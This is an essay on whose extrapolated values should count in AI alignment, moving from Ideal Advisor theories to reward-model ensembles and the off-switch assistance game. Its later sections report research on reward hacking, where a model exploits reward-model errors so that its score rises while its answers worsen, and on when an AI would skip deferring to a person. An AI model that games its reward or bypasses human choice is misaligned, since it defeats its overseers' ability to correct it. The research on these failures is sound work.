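Some procedures are easy to exclude, such as the potted-plant procedure, which Yudkowsky made up to show that calling a process a reading of Fred's volition doesn't make it one.

There are two obvious reasons to exclude the plant. The first is that its leaves would wave the same way whoever it replaced, so the result doesn't depend on Fred. This test is sound but weak. A procedure that works out what Fred wants and then reverses it would pass, because its result, v, depends completely on him. The second reason, which Yudkowsky gives, is that Fred would object. That excludes the reversal as well, and it makes Fred's own opinion of the procedure part of the test.

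Neither reason helps with the harder case in the same essay. Here Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and his helper wants to know what code he would write for a friendly AI. He would first need years of teaching, in which he would have to learn new skills, give up many beliefs he grew up with, and answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. This is the Fred whose quantum branches would write different AIs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of those later selves.

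All these Freds started as the same man and followed the same curriculum, with no absurd step along the way. Anyone who wants to exclude one of them needs a reason that doesn't exclude the others. The essay offers some reassurance by pointing out that today's Fred wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what either is. If the later Freds keep that wish, they agree on something important, even though they disagree about the code.

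### Knowing everything

Philosophers who explain a person's good in terms of their desires have long had to say which desires count. Richard Brandt, in a 1979 book, used the desires the person would have if fully informed, and Peter Railton defended a similar idea in 1986. On the version that Norlin (1995) describes in a review, what is good for someone is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully grasped, intellectually and imaginatively, their situation and the lives open to them. Philosophers call this informed self the Ideal Advisor. If we used this idea to decide which extrapolations are admissible, it would exclude any extrapolated self that has false beliefs or knows about a kind of life only as a list of facts.

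Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post, sets out the argument in steps. If the advisor judges a life without living it, he may miss something that only experience can teach. Otherwise, he can live the possible lives one after another, either remembering them all or forgetting each before starting the next.

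Suppose the student's advisor lives through the war and then through nursing the student's mother. If he remembers the war while he nurses her, he isn't living the life the student would have lived, because the student would have nursed her without those memories. If he forgets the war first, he lives the right life, but he may favour nursing at the end of one life and fighting at the end of the other. Someone must then combine these verdicts, which the advisor was supposed to make unnecessary.

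The post answers that the argument demands an advisor who never errs, and that no moral system could meet such a demand. For example, being unable to tell whether a computer is conscious doesn't refute the belief that it is wrong to switch off a conscious being. An advisor who makes rough comparisons could still be useful, as we are when we compare flavours of ice cream. This is a fair defence of the advisor, but it weakens the boundary, because several advisors with different rough judgments would then all be good enough. One commenter accepts this and suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives are incomparable.

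Connie Rosati, whose 1995 article Norlin reviews, doubts that a single advisor could appreciate very different lives. You can compare licorice and peach ice cream because eating one doesn't change who you are. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each take a certain sort of person to appreciate fully. An advisor who appreciated both would have to change so much between them that he would have no personality left with which to prefer either.

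Rosati also argues that even a coherent advisor might have no authority over the person. To understand how much your bluntness hurts your friends, your advisor needs empathy. If you have none, his empathetic advice may not move you. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the advisor is hard to imagine, not that he is impossible. He adds that both arguments no longer apply if "full information" means everything the person is *capable* of knowing. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts a person's ideals among their motives to counter a related argument, that full-information theories can't handle questions about what kind of person to become. This would help the student if he had a settled ideal, but he admires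 both the good son and the good soldier.

Even a perfectly informed student could reach either of two conclusions, because full information determines which arguments he hears but not their order. Let w be the weight he gives the war, starting at 0.5. Suppose his friends' case moves w halfway to 1, and his mother's case moves it halfway to 0.

| Who speaks first | Start | After the first | After the second |
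| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His friends | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| His mother | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

He hears the same arguments in both rows and ends up agreeing with whoever spoke last. Even ten arguments can be heard in 3,628,800 orders, and if any of those orders leads him to something like v, the set contains v.

The order in which we get evidence about an ordinary fact shouldn't affect our conclusion. If one report doubles the odds that the boat is safe and another halves them, a careful reasoner ends up with the same odds whichever came first. If the student's values were a fact and the arguments were evidence about it, we could treat any effect of the arguments' order as a mistake and correct it. But if his values are whatever he comes to value on reflection, it's unclear what the mistake would be.

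### Why correct a wish at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, turns this doubt into a general challenge by comparing a person's responses with a watch. We make sure a watch has fresh batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a weak battery could make the reading wrong. If the reading determined the time, it would always be right and nobody would need to check the battery. In the same way, if a person's desires make things good for them, why prefer the desires they would have in ideal conditions to the ones they have now?

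Sobel (2009) replied to this challenge in *Subjectivism and Idealization* with the case of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Getting what she wants wouldn't benefit her, and people who base a person's good on that person's desires usually accept this. Enoch disagreed with Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

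For an AI, the challenge separates two kinds of correction. The student wants a boat that will get him to Britain, so if the boat leaks, telling him helps him get what he already wants. Fred's box is the same kind of case. The student's own aims justify this correction, whichever account of what is good for him is right. His aims don't obviously justify making him calmer, more imaginative or more consistent, or having him reflect for ten years rather than five. Someone who thinks there are independent truths about what is good for him can defend these changes as ways to make him a better judge of those truths. Anyone else has to explain why what he would want if he were calm should guide what is done for him when he is agitated.

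Correcting beliefs is therefore the best-supported boundary, though it's quite weak. It excludes the student who thinks the boat is sound but keeps the good son, the good soldier, the meditator and possibly v.

### Asking the student how to extrapolate him

If the student's own aims justify the corrections, perhaps he should choose them himself. Yudkowsky wants volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and his procedure checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it determines Fred's volition.

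This would exclude the potted plant, but the student may be as torn about how to reflect as he is about what to do, trusting quiet study on some days and arguments with friends on others. His present opinions about reflection can also be wrong. If he asks the AI never to let him hear his friends' side, obeying him would protect a prejudice. It also isn't obvious why his opinions about method should overrule everything else he cares about. If he learned that quiet study would make him stop loving his mother, he might reasonably count that against it.

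It's tempting to let a wiser version of the student choose the procedure. But someone has to specify how to make him wiser, which takes a procedure. Write f(P) for the procedure that he would choose after reflecting by procedure P. If f(P) = P, the procedure endorses itself. Here is how his choices might go:

| He first reflects by | He would then choose |
| --- | --- |
| Quiet study | Quiet study |
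| A month in a monastery | Quiet study |
| Arguing with friends | Arguing with friends |
| Drill under a recruiting sergeant | Drill under a recruiting sergeant |

If there are finitely many procedures, following the arrows must eventually bring us to one that endorses itself or to a loop. Here we can reach three self-consistent end points, depending on where we begin. One of them, drill, is plainly bad, yet it will always pass its own test because it teaches a man to admire drill. Competent brainwashing would pass for the same reason.

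Yudkowsky writes that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent ones, or that they might all converge. He suggests that the AI could survey these and ask what humane philosophers would think of them, but answering that question requires another extrapolation. If several satisfactory end points remain, each best by its own standard, his response is "okay. Whatever", provided people end up somewhere nice to live. That is reasonable for someone who would be happy with any of them, but it doesn't help an AI that acts only where the end points agree, because such an AI has to include them all.

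One way to stop the regress is for the AI to describe each method to the student, without saying where it leads, and exclude those he rejects. He would presumably reject the drill and the monastery and keep the other two. This leaves more than one extrapolation and relies on his present judgment, which could be mistaken. But a mistaken exclusion is easier to notice and discuss if he made it himself than if it came from a thousand simulated years.

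### Nearby selves and common selves

Yudkowsky's notion of distance suggests another boundary, which admits only extrapolations the student would accept after a short explanation. This should reduce disagreement, because there are fewer steps at which his reflections can diverge. *CEV*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point about humanity as a whole. A fundamentalist Christian and a Marxist may treat their neighbours similarly but would design very different universes, and so "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes." Yudkowsky answered in the comments that extrapolation would mostly confront people with concrete situations, in which grand ideology matters less.

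The drawback of limiting the distance of an extrapolation is that people's values sometimes need to change a lot. Yudkowsky imagines showing America in 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. A limit on distance would have kept them at the values they already had. What counts as a short distance also depends on custom. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would see regret after such a change as we see Fred's regret about the box, and count both as short-distance.

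Yudkowsky's bias towards prevention suggests a compromise in which the AI would need approval from all the nearby extrapolations and no objection from the distant ones. But by the same monotonicity, each distant extrapolation allowed to object can only further restrict what the AI may do. The most distant ones are also the most likely to resemble v.

A plausibility threshold handles eccentrics more directly. In the earlier example of fifty independent versions that each favour an action with probability 0.9, all fifty agree about 0.5% of the time, but at least forty agree about 99% of the time. Requiring only forty to agree would therefore let the AI act almost every time. But the count and the plausibility weights are meaningful only within one idealization procedure. Mogensen mentions treating membership in a donor's set as a matter of degree, which would avoid pretending that the set has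 a sharp boundary. The AI would still have to decide what degree of membership is enough for an extrapolation to block an action.

### Discarding procedures until they agree

The remaining idea is to compare the procedures with one another and exclude those that don't fit. Arbital comes close to this when it advises rethinking any construal on which wishes fail to cohere *everywhere*.

The poisoned soup example supports part of this advice. We are much surer that the student doesn't want poison than we are of any theory of reflection, so a procedure that leaves the matter open has probably gone wrong. But the example also shows that wholesale incoherence can come from one bad extrapolation in an otherwise sensible set. Before rebuilding the definition, the designers should look for the smallest group of extrapolations whose removal restores the obvious agreements, and ask what produced those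 extrapolations.

Arbital's own footnote, about projects that need a dozen tries, shows the danger in repeating this. Suppose that a flawed definition has a 1 in 10 chance of looking coherent anyway. A project that tries twelve flawed definitions, each independent of the last, has a chance of

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

of finding one that passes. The designers would then stop looking. If they kept back a second check, which they never used while revising and which a flawed definition also passes 1 time in 10, the chance that some flawed definition would pass both falls to about 11%. This works only if they don't start revising in response to the second check too.

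Discarding extrapolations can also decide the question that the AI was supposed to ask. Some of the student's extrapolations favour Britain and others favour the village. The designers can make the rest unanimous for Britain by dropping those that put his mother first, or for the village by dropping those that put the war first. Any preference found in at least one extrapolation becomes unanimous once the extrapolations without it are dropped. Agreement produced this way is no evidence about the student's values.

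A useful test is whether they would still have discarded a procedure if it had reached the opposite conclusion. They would reject one that kept the student awake for a week whether it sent him to Britain or to the village, because sleeplessness is a defect in the method. If they notice the sleeplessness when the procedure sends him to the village but overlook it when it sends him to Britain, they have chosen Britain for him.

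The designers should exclude v for favouring poison even though doing so fails this test, but they should admit that they assumed the verdict on poison and did not discover it. The remaining extrapolations can still provide evidence about questions that played no part in the selection, such as whether to hide a radio in the attic. But if the designers also exclude extrapolations for putting his mother first, the vote on the radio is biased too, because those extrapolations would have opposed hiding it.

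Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the extrapolated outcome and answers only yes or no. A single veto gives the judge very little power to steer the outcome. But if the designers rebuild the extrapolation after each "no" and ask again, the judge can keep refusing until a favourite outcome appears, so the number of refusals allowed matters as much as the judge's character.

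If the remaining extrapolations still disagree after the defensible exclusions, the designers may have to accept that there is no more agreement to find. If the pizza eater's answer varies wildly with how someone explains the circle, Arbital suggests falling back on simpler kinds of help, such as letting them pick their own topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

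## Reward-model ensembles and assistance games: the rules in AI designs

Even if designers knew which values belonged in the admissible set, they would still have to get those values into a machine. Usually, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and fit a *reward model*, a program that predicts their choices by scoring each answer. They then train the AI to produce answers with high scores. One reward model gives one ranking, so it can't represent a student who is torn between two rankings.

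Two recent designs apply rules such as unanimity and maximality to a set of utility functions. They work with the trade-offs people accept and the choices they make now, and don't extrapolate to what anyone would want after more learning or reflection. But an AI with a set of extrapolations would also have to learn the set from data and interpret disagreements within it.

### Why one score hides a hard choice

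Wang illustrates the problem with donor livers. Offering a liver to patients further away may help someone sicker, but the longer journey is riskier for the organ. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used US registry data to simulate hundreds of allocation policies, including one that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Once the penalty is set, this policy always produces a single ranking, so it never marks a choice between two patients as hard. The researchers also identified the dominated policies and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

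A list of undominated options doesn't show which choices are hard either. Someone who always values an apple at 1.5 oranges is indifferent between a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges, because each is worth 8.5 oranges to them. Someone with no fixed exchange rate may be unable to rank the baskets. Both baskets are on the list in either case, because each has more of one fruit than the other.

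Such a list in effect allows every possible weighting of the objectives. One option beats another on all weightings only if it does at least as well on every objective. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can therefore both appear on the list, because some weighting puts almost all the weight on cake.

### An ensemble of weightings

Wang proposes an AI with several reward models. Each has its own precise weights, and the weights cover only trade-offs that a reasonable person could accept. If every model ranks the same option first, the AI prefers it. If the models disagree, the AI treats the choice as hard. Ensembles of models usually vote or average their scores, but Wang's design requires unanimity.

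Suppose the AI scores each of the student's options on how much it helps the war effort and how well it cares for his mother. Staying scores 2 and 10, leaving scores 10 and 2, and leaving by a slightly safer boat scores 11 and 2. Three reward models give the war effort weights of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and each gives the remaining weight to his mother's care.

| Option | War weight 0.45 | War weight 0.5 | War weight 0.55 |
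| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 6.4 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Leave | 5.6 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Leave by the safer boat | 6.05 | 6.5 | 6.95 |

The model with equal weights would score staying and leaving equally, and would then score the safer boat above staying. The ensemble can't rank staying against either boat, because the model with a weight of 0.45 on the war still scores staying above both. All three models score the safer boat above the first one. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test.

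The safer boat would have to score nearly 11.8 for the war before all three models ranked it above staying. If the weights ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, a score of 11 would be enough. The improvement needed to settle a choice therefore depends on the range of weights, which somebody has to choose.

The ensemble is worse at recognizing equality. Suppose two options differ by d₁ on the war and d₂ on his mother. A model with weight w on the war ranks them equal if

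w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂ = 0

and this can hold for two different weights only if d₁ and d₂ are both 0. Wang accordingly has the models report equality when the options are completely identical. But you were indifferent between two quite different baskets of fruit. To represent your indifference, every model would have to use your rate of 1.5 oranges to an apple. The models should therefore differ only on trade-offs for which the person has no fixed rate.

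Wang takes the structure from Hájek and Rabinowicz's *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021), which starts from the set of permissible preference orderings. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and the two are incommensurable if the orderings disagree. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the orderings to members of a jury inside one person's head.

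This is dominance again, but an ordering now belongs to the set if it's a fitting way to value the options, whether or not the person would reach it by reflecting. That would exclude the eccentric extrapolation in which the student wants his soup poisoned, however he might come to want that. The drawback is that somebody must first judge which preferences are fitting.

Hájek and Rabinowicz also call an option "almost better" if nearly all the permissible orderings favor it. A designer might be tempted to let the AI act on this weaker relation, but it isn't transitive. In one of their examples, three orderings rank four options from best to worst as follows:

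| Ordering | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O₁ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| O₂ | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| O₃ | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the three orderings rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3, yet all three rank 1 above 4. An AI that traded whenever two-thirds of its models ranked the new option higher could therefore go from 1 to 4 and end up worse off according to every model. Raising the threshold to 95% only makes the path longer, since the same construction then needs 21 options.

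Once the ensemble has found a hard choice, the AI could pass it to a person, pick an option arbitrarily, or change its own weights until it has a preference. People sometimes change their weights by deliberating, but Wang knows of no technology that would let an AI do something comparable, and warns that an AI able to revise its objectives might end up with ones we don't share. Passing the choice to a person is safer, but a self-driving car may not have time to ask. Wang explores the ensemble only as a concept and doesn't test it.

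### Act, ask or do nothing

A machine can pass the choice to a person in an *assistance game*, a model in which the machine tries to satisfy the person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version called the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reworks that game so that the machine learns from a person's choices.

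The machine has thought of a new option that might improve on the status quo. It can act on the option immediately, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then accepts or refuses. Suppose the AI has papers for Britain and thinks the student equally likely to gain 4 or lose 4 by leaving. Sending him is worth 0 on average, and so is doing nothing. Deferring is worth 2, because he'll accept only if he gains. In general, for two options x and o with uncertain values,

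average of max(x, o) ≥ max(average of x, average of o)

so an uncertain AI can't do better than to ask a person who always chooses what is best for them.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the AI is certain that the student would gain 4 by leaving, but he would wrongly refuse one time in ten if asked. Sending him is worth 4 and deferring is worth 3.6, so the AI sends him without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an AI with no uncertainty never defers to a person who makes such mistakes. If it is also penalized for asking, it never asks anyone, so they advise people who want to stay in charge not to penalize an AI for asking.

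Whether an uncertain AI defers to an error-prone person depends on how large the uncertainty and the errors are. The AI's ability to tell a mistake from a hard choice therefore matters a great deal.

### How forced choices look like mistakes

Developers who collect preference data usually make people pick one of two answers, even when they can't rank the two. Benavoli and colleagues model this forced choice for someone with two utility functions. The person combines the functions using a weight that varies slightly from one choice to the next.

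Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which option x beats option y on the two utility functions, let t be the average weight on the first function, and let τ be the weight's standard deviation, which they assume is small. The chance that the person picks x is then approximately

Φ( (t·D₁ + (1 − t)·D₂) / (τ·|D₁ − D₂|) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose leaving beats staying by 6 if the student puts the war first and loses by 6 if he puts his mother first. If his weight on the war is normally distributed with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.1, the average advantage of leaving divided by its standard deviation is 0.6 / (0.1 × 12) = 0.5. He'll choose to leave about 69% of the time and to stay about 31%. An AI that assumes he has one utility function will conclude that he keeps making mistakes, although both choices are rational given his weight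 at the time.

An AI that is also certain of its estimate would stop consulting him. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start" because they force people to choose. Wang makes a related complaint about inferring preferences from a single choice. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have already preferred it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deciding.

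The formula also suggests how an AI might recognize a hard choice. If the student compares two boats and the safer one is better by 1 on both utility functions, the denominator is 0 and he always picks the safer boat. If he were just careless, he would sometimes pick the other one. So if he is consistent about the boats but keeps changing his mind about leaving, conflicting values are a better explanation than carelessness.

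### What Proposition 5 permits

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person say that neither option is better, and giving the AI a list of utilities instead of one. Their Proposition 5 then covers the same cases as before. If the person is rational, deferring is never dominated, whether or not the AI is uncertain. If the person makes mistakes, deferring is always dominated when the AI is certain, but when the AI is uncertain, whether deferring is dominated depends on the numbers.

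They regard this as recovering the result for a single utility function, but the guarantee is weaker. An uncertain AI that maximizes expected utility does best by deferring to a rational person when it has one utility function, but when it has several, deferring is only one of the moves that no other move dominates.

In the student's original options, Britain scores (1, 0) and the default scores (0.3, 0.3). If the AI asks him, he keeps the default, because Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person refuses anything that isn't better than the status quo. Asking is therefore worth (0.3, 0.3), and sending him to Britain without asking is worth (1, 0). Neither dominates the other, so maximality permits both.

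Benavoli and colleagues say that when moves are incomparable, the machine remains undecided and takes no action. This is Bewley's inertia, which doesn't follow from their proof. An AI that picked at random among undominated moves would sometimes send the student to Britain without asking.

### What the simulation tested

Benavoli and colleagues tested the theory with real learning methods in 1,000 simulations. Each drew a random utility function for the person, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had a machine learn from those before choosing one of the three moves. They compared four learning methods. One produced a single best estimate of the utility function, much as an ordinary neural network would, and the other three tracked uncertainty in different ways.

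The machine with the single estimate never deferred. The other three made similar decisions, and the most accurate method, which also used the most computation, came closest to the ideal. This supports the claim that an AI needs to represent uncertainty. It doesn't test the claim about incomplete preferences, because every simulated person had one utility function.

In a separate example, the simulated person has two utility functions. One option scores about (9.1, 8.9) and another about (9.5, 3.1), so the person accepts either, since each is better on one function. From 100 such choices, the machine recovered both utility functions, up to changes that preserve each function's ranking. Such data are enough to apply dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, but not rules that need a common scale.

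Critics object that an AI should reason with sets of probabilities, because it often lacks the evidence for precise ones. Benavoli and colleagues reply that how the AI learns is separate from what it learns about. An AI can use ordinary Bayesian updating, with precise probabilities, to learn that a person's preferences are incomplete. In the example, it might be 90% sure that the student has two utility functions, neither of which is the right one, and 10% sure that he has only one.

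This is a good answer, and it separates two things that are easy to confuse. The 90% describes what the AI doesn't know about the student, while the two functions describe what is unsettled in him. More data should move the 90% up or down without merging the functions. But the AI has to allow for more than one function from the start, and in the example the designers fixed the number at two.

### Ensembles built to resist reward hacking

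Most reward-model ensembles are meant to reduce *reward hacking*, in which an AI trained hard against one reward model learns to exploit its errors and produces answers that score well but that nobody wanted. An answer that one model scores too highly may get lower scores from others, so developers train several models and combine their scores cautiously.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) includes a typical ensemble of five reward models among the methods it compares. Following Coste and colleagues (2024), it combines the models' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score is Gamma-maximin applied to reward models. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compares its own method with ensembles of the same kind.

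A single formula connects these ways of combining scores, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show. If r is an answer's score, which varies across the models, its cautious score is

−β·log(average of e^(−r/β))

where a smaller β means more caution. As β grows, the result approaches the average score, and as β shrinks towards 0, it approaches the lowest. Keeping only the first two terms of the formula's expansion gives the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the penalty for disagreement. Applied to two equally weighted extrapolations of the student, the formula gives these results:

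| β | Britain, scoring 1 and 0 | Resistance job, scoring 0.4 and 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.4 |

The AI switches from Britain to the job as β falls, though nothing about the student has changed. Like Gamma-maximin, the formula requires a common scale. But standard reward models learn only the difference between two answers' scores, so each model's zero is arbitrary.

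Duffey's *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) uses a related kind of caution. It uses "admissible" for a policy that meets an institution's limits on the chance of breaking a constraint and on the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, not for a reasonable extrapolation. In a test with 200,000 simulated runs per policy, two policies had nearly equal expected utilities, 8.75 and 8.87, but broke the constraint in 7.8% and 2.0% of runs, respectively. Duffey's framework allows for uncertain values, but this test holds them fixed.

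A 95% threshold on plausibility weight can let through an action that is unbearable on the other 5%. Duffey's average over the worst cases would catch that action, but unlike the threshold, it would need a common scale.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that combining reward models cautiously can substantially reduce reward hacking, particularly when the training labels contain errors. It also notes that models trained from different random starting points, or even different models, may still make the same mistakes.

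*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which a language model was trained on school maths problems. Four judges scored each answer: the model itself and three other language models. The reward was the average of the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to "Yes", which punishes a single low score quite heavily. If three judges give 90% and one gives 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a score of 29%. Accuracy improved at first, but with more training it fell while the reward kept rising.

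The test averaged the judges' scores instead of requiring them all to approve, so it isn't a direct test of unanimity. But it shows that a group's average score can rise while the answers get worse. An AI that searches many possible actions for one that all its models score as acceptable will tend to find actions that they all score too highly.

### Training noise or unsettled values

Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble mostly measures training noise. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' scores and treats a high value as a sign that the reward is unreliable. According to the paper, an AI that maximizes the average score soon finds answers that some of the models, but not all, wrongly score highly. Treating disagreement as a sign of unreliability makes sense if the models are several attempts to learn one set of preferences, but Wang's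 models are meant to disagree even when they have learned everything.

Noise can make equal options look incomparable even under the small-improvement test. Suppose two options are exactly equal, and five reward models each estimate the gap between them with independent errors whose standard deviation is 1. If one option then improves by 0.1, each model has only about a 54% chance of scoring it higher. All five models agree on which option is better about 7% of the time, so the improvement will nearly always fail to settle the choice.

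More data reduces disagreement caused by errors. If the errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, 10,000 times as much data reduces them to 0.01, and all five models will rate the improved option higher. Three models with weights of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 would still disagree about whether the student should leave, because their disagreement doesn't come from errors.

But if developers train all the models on forced choices, more data can remove real conflicts as well. The student chose to leave 69% of the time, so each model will learn that leaving is slightly better. With enough data, the whole ensemble will favor leaving for Britain, although he has no preference. The models' agreement would then provide no more evidence than one model's prediction, and an AI that acts on agreement would act confidently when it should hold back.

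Letting people answer "neither" would help, but Wang doubts that most people can tell being indifferent from finding two options incomparable. They may not need to, because the AI can test for the difference. If the student says "neither" about staying and leaving, the AI can offer him the safer boat and ask again. If he still says "neither", and reliably prefers the safer boat to the first one, the AI can infer that he finds staying and leaving incomparable.

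Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give an ensemble's disagreement a definite meaning by training the ensemble to match disagreement between people. If 70% of the people who compare two answers prefer the first, models holding 70% of the ensemble's weight should prefer it too. The researchers trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, where the average share of judges siding with the majority ranged from 63% to 84%. Ensembles of two to four models matched the judges' splits on new prompts better than any single model could, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

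The same method might work on one person's repeated choices, with the split showing how often each side of the person wins. But Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same splits, so nobody can recover the true mixture from them. Suppose half of the ensemble favors hiding a radio in the student's attic, and half, possibly the same half, favors hiring a doctor for his mother. If the halves are different, each may gain from a package of both, as in the earlier bargain. If they are the same, the rest of the ensemble loses on both questions. The split on each question is 50% in either case, so the AI would have to ask the student about the package.
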